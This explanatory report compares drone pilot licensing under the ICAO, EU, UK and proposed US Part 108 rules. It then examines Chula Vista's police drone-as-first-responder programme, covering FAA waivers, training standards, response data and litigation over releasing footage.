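The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has its own remote pilot licence, meant for drones that fly internationally by instruments in the same airspace as airliners. Pilots must be at least 18, hold the same class of medical certificate as air traffic controllers, and prove their knowledge and skill. Part 108 is for low flights within one country, which partly explains why the two sets of rules differ.

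The European Union's rules are a closer comparison. They divide drone flights into three groups by risk:

| EU category | Typical flight | What the pilot needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | A small drone, within sight | An online course and test for most drones; a further exam and self-taught practice to fly some drones closer to people |
| Specific | Most flights beyond visual line of sight | Whatever training the authorisation or standard scenario requires |
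| Certified | Carrying passengers, or other high-risk work | A full licence |

For the specific category, a company normally assesses the risks and applies to the national aviation authority for an authorisation, which sets out what its pilots must be able to do. The EU regulation lists the minimum skills, and these suit control-centre work better than the Part 107 exam does. They include managing automation and workload, maintaining situational awareness and handing over to a colleague.

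For simpler flights, the EU has standard scenarios that a company can follow without a separate authorisation. The pilot must pass a theory exam and a practical assessment. A company that meets the requirements can do the practical assessment itself, so the EU also trusts companies to some extent to judge their own staff. An organisation with a "light UAS operator certificate" can approve some of its own operations.

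In the EU, a company running an autonomous flight in the specific category must make sure that somebody is responsible for each task throughout, but it does not need one pilot for the whole flight. The FAA's proposal is similar, except that the EU sets out the skills a remote pilot needs, while the FAA would rely more on the company and the drone's manual.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's three categories after leaving the Union but has since changed the details. Its standard qualification for commercial flights within sight, the General VLOS Certificate, requires a theory exam and a practical flying test with an assessor approved by the Civil Aviation Authority. The authority has introduced higher remote pilot certificates for flights beyond visual line of sight. A British pilot may therefore have to pass a flying test for work that an American can do after a written exam. Part 108 would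 increase this difference by removing the exam for more difficult flights.

The British and European rules show that a regulator can make the company responsible and still check the person at the console. They don't show that this approach is safer than the US proposal, which would require comparing accident rates for similar flights. Stricter testing can also keep useful services from starting.

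### Where the rule stands

In a 2024 law, Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to finish the rule. The FAA missed the first deadline by nearly 11 months. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, which moved the deadline for the final rule to 7 December 2026. A June 2025 presidential order had set a faster schedule, under which DLA Piper (2025) expected a final rule by about March or April 2026.

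The proposal's official record lists 1,025,014 comments (FAA, 2025). Totals of that size often include many copies of the same letter, so the count is a poor measure of opposition. But the FAA has to respond to every significant concern, even if only one person raised it. DLA Piper expected the agency to change the rule to address some of these concerns. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position.

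On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent its final rule to the White House office that reviews major regulations. The rule's contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December, four days before the deadline, AVweb reported that the review was still under way. The article also mentioned a GAO report that found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

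No final text had appeared by then, so it was not known whether the FAA had restored some kind of licence, changed the five-hour minimum or kept its right-of-way rules. If the deadline passed without a final rule, the proposal would not take effect, and Part 107, its waivers and the separate approvals for delivery companies would continue to apply.

The FAA has meanwhile kept approving unusual flights one at a time. In November 2026 it authorised the drone company Skyways to fly from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, inspecting a pipeline route and simulating an equipment delivery on the way. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the FAA used a waiver under a different section of the 2024 law.

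## Police drones flown from a control room

US police departments already fly drones beyond visual line of sight without Part 108, under FAA waivers. The waivers allow "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone flies to an emergency call and sends back video, often before officers arrive. Chula Vista, California, started the first of these programmes in 2018.

### From the emergency call to the video

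Chula Vista's remote pilots are police officers who work in a room at headquarters, in front of a wall of maps and data feeds. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a repost of a San Diego Union-Tribune article, describes how a drone is launched. People in the room hear the emergency call live, and a map marks the caller's location. The officer at the console, called the teleoperator, can send a drone from a rooftop before anyone assigns the call to a patrol car. The drone climbs to 200 or 300 feet, and its video goes to officers' phones and car computers.

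In 2019, callers reported a man waving what looked like a gun. According to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026), a drone arrived in about 90 seconds, and the teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the object. Officers learned that it was a lighter before they approached him.

The department has two full-time pilots. One works from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., Monday to Thursday, and the other covers weekends from 7 a.m. to midnight. On that schedule, nobody is flying after 7 p.m. from Monday to Thursday. The weekend coverage is 17 hours a day, so presumably someone else works part of it.

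To join the team, officers apply, have an interview, pass the FAA exam and attend a week-long school. They then train for four hours a month and must fly at least 40 hours a year.

### Who launches, who films and who ends the flight

In Chula Vista, a police officer decides whether a call justifies a drone, and a remote pilot then flies it, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023). The pilots are also police officers, so one person can do both jobs. City policy forbids using drones for general patrol or surveillance.

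The pilot also controls the camera. The department's spokesman, Manny Salazar, told the Union-Tribune that pilots may not point it downward unless the drone is directly over the location of the call. This reduces filming on the way but can't prevent it, because a camera facing forward at 250 feet can still see many backyards. The California Court of Appeal noted that the camera records throughout the flight and would sometimes capture private backyards.

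The pilot in command has the final say on safety, so they can bring the drone back even if officers at the scene want to keep watching. Authority is less clear when several agencies work together. The Oregon Department of Aviation's *Oregon Public Agency UAS Operations and Policy Manual Template* (2026) tells agencies to agree before take-off who can start, direct and end the flight. They should ask who requested the drone, who is paying for it, who is directing it and who benefits.

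### What the response times show

By 8 May 2026, Chula Vista had flown more than 25,000 missions. The drone arrived first on 17,170 of them, about 69%, in an average of 97 seconds. That average excludes every flight on which officers arrived first, so it does not reliably show how long a typical caller waits. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives a broader comparison, reporting that drones take four to five minutes on average to reach emergency calls and officers take six to nine.

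The department also counts 4,629 calls, about 19% of missions, that patrol officers did not have to attend. An earlier article in Western City put the share at almost 25%. Government Technology found that this was most likely with reports of disturbances or suspicious activity. The drone officer can also telephone the caller, which may explain some of the avoided visits. The count does not show that staying away was the right decision, because a drone may find an empty street after a suspect has gone indoors.

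A fairer test would compare similar calls handled with and without a drone. The gaps in the pilots' schedule might make this possible, although weekday evenings differ from weekday afternoons in more than drone availability.

The programme costs $1.5 million a year to run. The department flew its last 5,000 missions in about 22 months, at roughly $550 each. If the only benefit were sparing patrol officers a trip, each call cleared by drone would cost about $3,000. The case for the programme therefore depends mostly on the calls where early video keeps someone from getting hurt. The acting police chief, Dan Peak, said drones had prevented many potential shootings, but there is no way to count them.

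### How quickly approvals grew

Charles Werner, who directs the public-safety drone group DRONERESPONDERS, described the growth in Police1's *Preparing public safety for the next era of shared airspace*. He wrote that approvals rose from about 50 in six years to more than 1,000 within six months of the FAA's changes in 2025. FAA data support the claim of rapid growth, but not those numbers:

| Period | Waivers | Where the figure comes from |
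| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | An FAA representative, cited by EFF |
| April to September 2025 | More than 400 | DroneXL's count |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | More than 1,000 agencies | FAA records released to EFF |
| Listed by 30 November 2026 | 1,600 | The FAA's online list |

The digital-rights group EFF obtained the records under freedom of information law. They imply that monthly approvals rose about eightfold, from about 12 to about 100, while Werner's figures would imply a rise of more than two-hundredfold. His figure of 50 may count only dedicated first-responder programmes, whereas the FAA's figure of 976 covers similar operations more generally. But the agency took about ten months, not six, to pass 1,000 approvals under the new process.

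Werner also put the current pace at about 125 approvals a month. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, counted more than 1,100 waivers by March 2026. If the FAA list covers the same type of waiver, the pace since then has been closer to 60 a month.

A police department can have a waiver without having a drone programme. San Diego's is on the FAA's list, but the Union-Tribune reported in mid-2026 that the department was still assessing whether to start one.

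### What a waiver requires, and what it leaves open

Government-run police and fire departments can request the waiver by email, and DroneXL reports that the FAA approved several of the first applications within two or three days. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) explains the terms. About 87% of applicants choose a version that keeps the drone below 200 feet or close to buildings and other obstacles, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. The rest have equipment that detects other aircraft, and can fly up to 400 feet. Both versions last 48 months and come with these conditions:

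- Each drone needs its own remote pilot, unless the FAA separately approves another arrangement.
- The drone must have a flashing anti-collision light.
- Visibility must be at least three miles.
- The department must report incidents, but does not have to send regular reports of its flights.

Ground observers are optional. The pilot must still avoid endangering other aircraft.

The FAA expects staff to be trained but leaves most of the detail to the police department. It describes drone as first responder as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". Under the public-aircraft rules, the department is responsible for its pilots' qualifications and training, and for aircraft maintenance. The department also decides which calls justify a flight, how long the drone may watch someone and what happens to the video.

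Volunteer fire departments usually have to use a similar waiver under Part 107, for which the FAA (2025) requires a named "Responsible Person" to initial and sign a safety checklist.

The FAA also warns departments not to treat every call as a life-or-death emergency, because a failing drone could injure people below. Outside such emergencies, most drones flown over people need a parachute or must meet federal safety standards. In Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, John Meehan of the FAA says agencies regularly "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders while claiming that they need a waiver for safety.

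### An airline pilot's criticism

The airline pilot Jason Damman, in *How an aviation mindset can strengthen drone as first responder programs*, argues that departments are expanding what their drones can do faster than they are building the training and supervision to support it. A waiver lets a department fly, but does not make it ready to. He wants departments to copy five airline practices:

1. Assess the risks before flying, and set fixed conditions for cancelling a flight so that pilots do not have to decide under pressure.
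2. Use written procedures and checklists for normal flights and emergencies.
3. Train crews and commanders to share information and challenge each other's mistakes.
4. Collect reports of near misses and look for patterns.
5. Test pilots regularly on emergencies such as a lost link.

Damman teaches drone certification and advises public safety agencies, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. He also argues mostly from airline experience. Werner says that data from these programmes show an exceptionally low risk of collision with crewed aircraft. That is reassuring, but it does not cover the risk of a drone falling on a pedestrian. Without regular flight reports, the FAA would struggle to calculate an accident rate that could resolve the question.

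The crash at Nogales supports Damman's argument, since the pilot skipped a checklist and had not finished his training. Damman's criticism seems more relevant to a small department that has just received its waiver than to Chula Vista, which has eight years' experience and trains its pilots every month.

### Oregon's training template

In July 2026 the Oregon Department of Aviation (2026) released a training and testing supplement to its model manual. The department's director, Kenji Sugahara, said agencies needed to prove that their staff were ready "before a real emergency, not after something goes wrong". Ryan (2026), in *Oregon Adds Public Drone Training Framework*, contrasts the supplement with the online refresher that the FAA requires of Part 107 pilots.

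The supplement includes a bank of written test questions, practical flying tests, and checklists for deciding when not to launch. It sets different standards for each job:

| Role | Initial training | Later training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote pilot | Law and privacy, the particular aircraft, emergency procedures, supervised flying | A flying check and an emergency drill every year |
| Teleoperator | The launch console, which calls justify a drone, lost-link settings, privacy controls | Console practice every quarter; an emergency drill and a privacy update every year |
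| Airspace monitor | Local airports and heliports, recognising aircraft, lost-link procedure | A refresher and a drill in keeping aircraft apart every year |
| Anyone flying for the police | Legal process, civil liberties, handling evidence | A legal update and an evidence drill every year; a review after any complaint |

The manual also includes public-records training for the whole team. Together, the two documents cover all five of Damman's practices. The teleoperator standards are especially useful because a skilled pilot who launches drones from a dock can still choose the wrong lost-link setting or let the wrong people see the video.

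The template is optional, and agencies can change it before adopting it. Many of its numbers are only suggestions, such as ten hours on an aircraft before higher-risk missions. The agency's own chief pilot oversees standards and flying checks, and in a small agency may also run the programme. An outside examiner would help here for the same reason as under Part 108.

Agencies also need to check the manual before using it. Its sample risk assessment gives three hazards the same likelihood and severity but rates their overall risk as 4, 3 and 1, so an agency that copied it unchanged would start with inconsistent risk ratings.

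Oregon requires public agencies to register their drones with the state, report each year how often and why they flew them, and publish a policy on how they store and share the data and how long they keep it. The template leaves the retention period blank for each agency to fill in.

### The fight over Chula Vista's videos

Chula Vista publishes a map and a short explanation of every flight, so a resident can find out why a drone passed overhead. The published information does not show what the camera filmed. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, the publisher of La Prensa San Diego, asked for all the drone video from March of that year to check the police department's assurances that it did not spy on residents, according to KPBS (2023).

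The city refused, arguing that officers treat every emergency call as a possible crime and that all the footage was therefore exempt as records of investigations. A trial judge agreed. In December 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected the blanket exemption and divided the footage into three categories:

- Footage in an investigation file is exempt from disclosure.
- Footage of a suspected crime is also exempt, even if police never opened a file.
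- Footage from other calls, such as a water leak or a mountain lion, is not exempt as an investigation record. The city can still withhold it if the public interest in doing so clearly outweighs the interest in releasing it.

The city also objected to the work involved. The request covered nearly 92 hours of footage from about 370 calls. Blurring faces and private places takes about an hour for every three minutes of video, so the job would take 1,833 hours, or 229 working days. The court agreed that the footage raised serious privacy concerns and sent the case back to the trial judge to weigh them.

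The city's privacy argument also helps explain why Castañares wanted the videos. If it takes most of a working year to remove private details from one month of footage before release, residents have good reason to ask what the drones are filming.

The California Supreme Court denied Chula Vista's petition for review in April 2024, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger. Departments must therefore assess requests for drone footage case by case, McNabb reports in *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case* (2025). After about four years of litigation, a court ordered the city to hand over footage and pay Castañares's legal fees, the Union-Tribune reported.

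Better records would make such requests easier to answer. In an interview with Zorz (2026, *Drone program compliance*), Nick Donarski, whose company sells drone software, says pilots often fail to record the call number or who has handled the video, so the department cannot reconstruct the flight when a defence lawyer asks about it months later. Departments also have to decide how long to keep the video. Deleting it quickly protects people filmed by chance, but may destroy the evidence for a complaint. Departments could delete footage of the journey sooner than footage of the scene, unless someone has complained.

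### Which calls deserve a drone?

Salazar said Chula Vista uses drones only for high-priority calls. But according to EFF, Government Technology analysed the department's data and found that it often sent drones to low-risk calls about loud music, mental health and homeless people. Early in the pandemic, the department also used drones to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024).

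Limiting drones to serious emergencies would reduce this kind of surveillance, but it would also remove much of the saving in patrol time, because minor calls are the ones officers can most often skip. A city has to decide whether saving officers a trip to a call such as a noisy party justifies filming the gardens along the drone's route.

EFF also objects that drones can see into backyards and windows, often from too far away for people to notice. Flock Safety, which sells drones to police, has added licence-plate readers to some of them. This could weaken one of the police's legal arguments, because the Court of Appeal distinguished Chula Vista's videos from automatic plate scans partly on the basis that an officer chooses to send a drone to a particular call. A drone that scanned every car it passed would collect data on people who had nothing to do with the call.

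The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants residents to have a say before a police department buys drones. California already requires police to give notice and write a policy first, and city councils must review drone use each year. Chula Vista's council unanimously approved its police department's latest report in April 2026. The first of the new federal waivers expire in spring 2029. The FAA grants these waivers on the basis of flight safety, so limits on the cameras will have to come from legislatures, courts or city councils.
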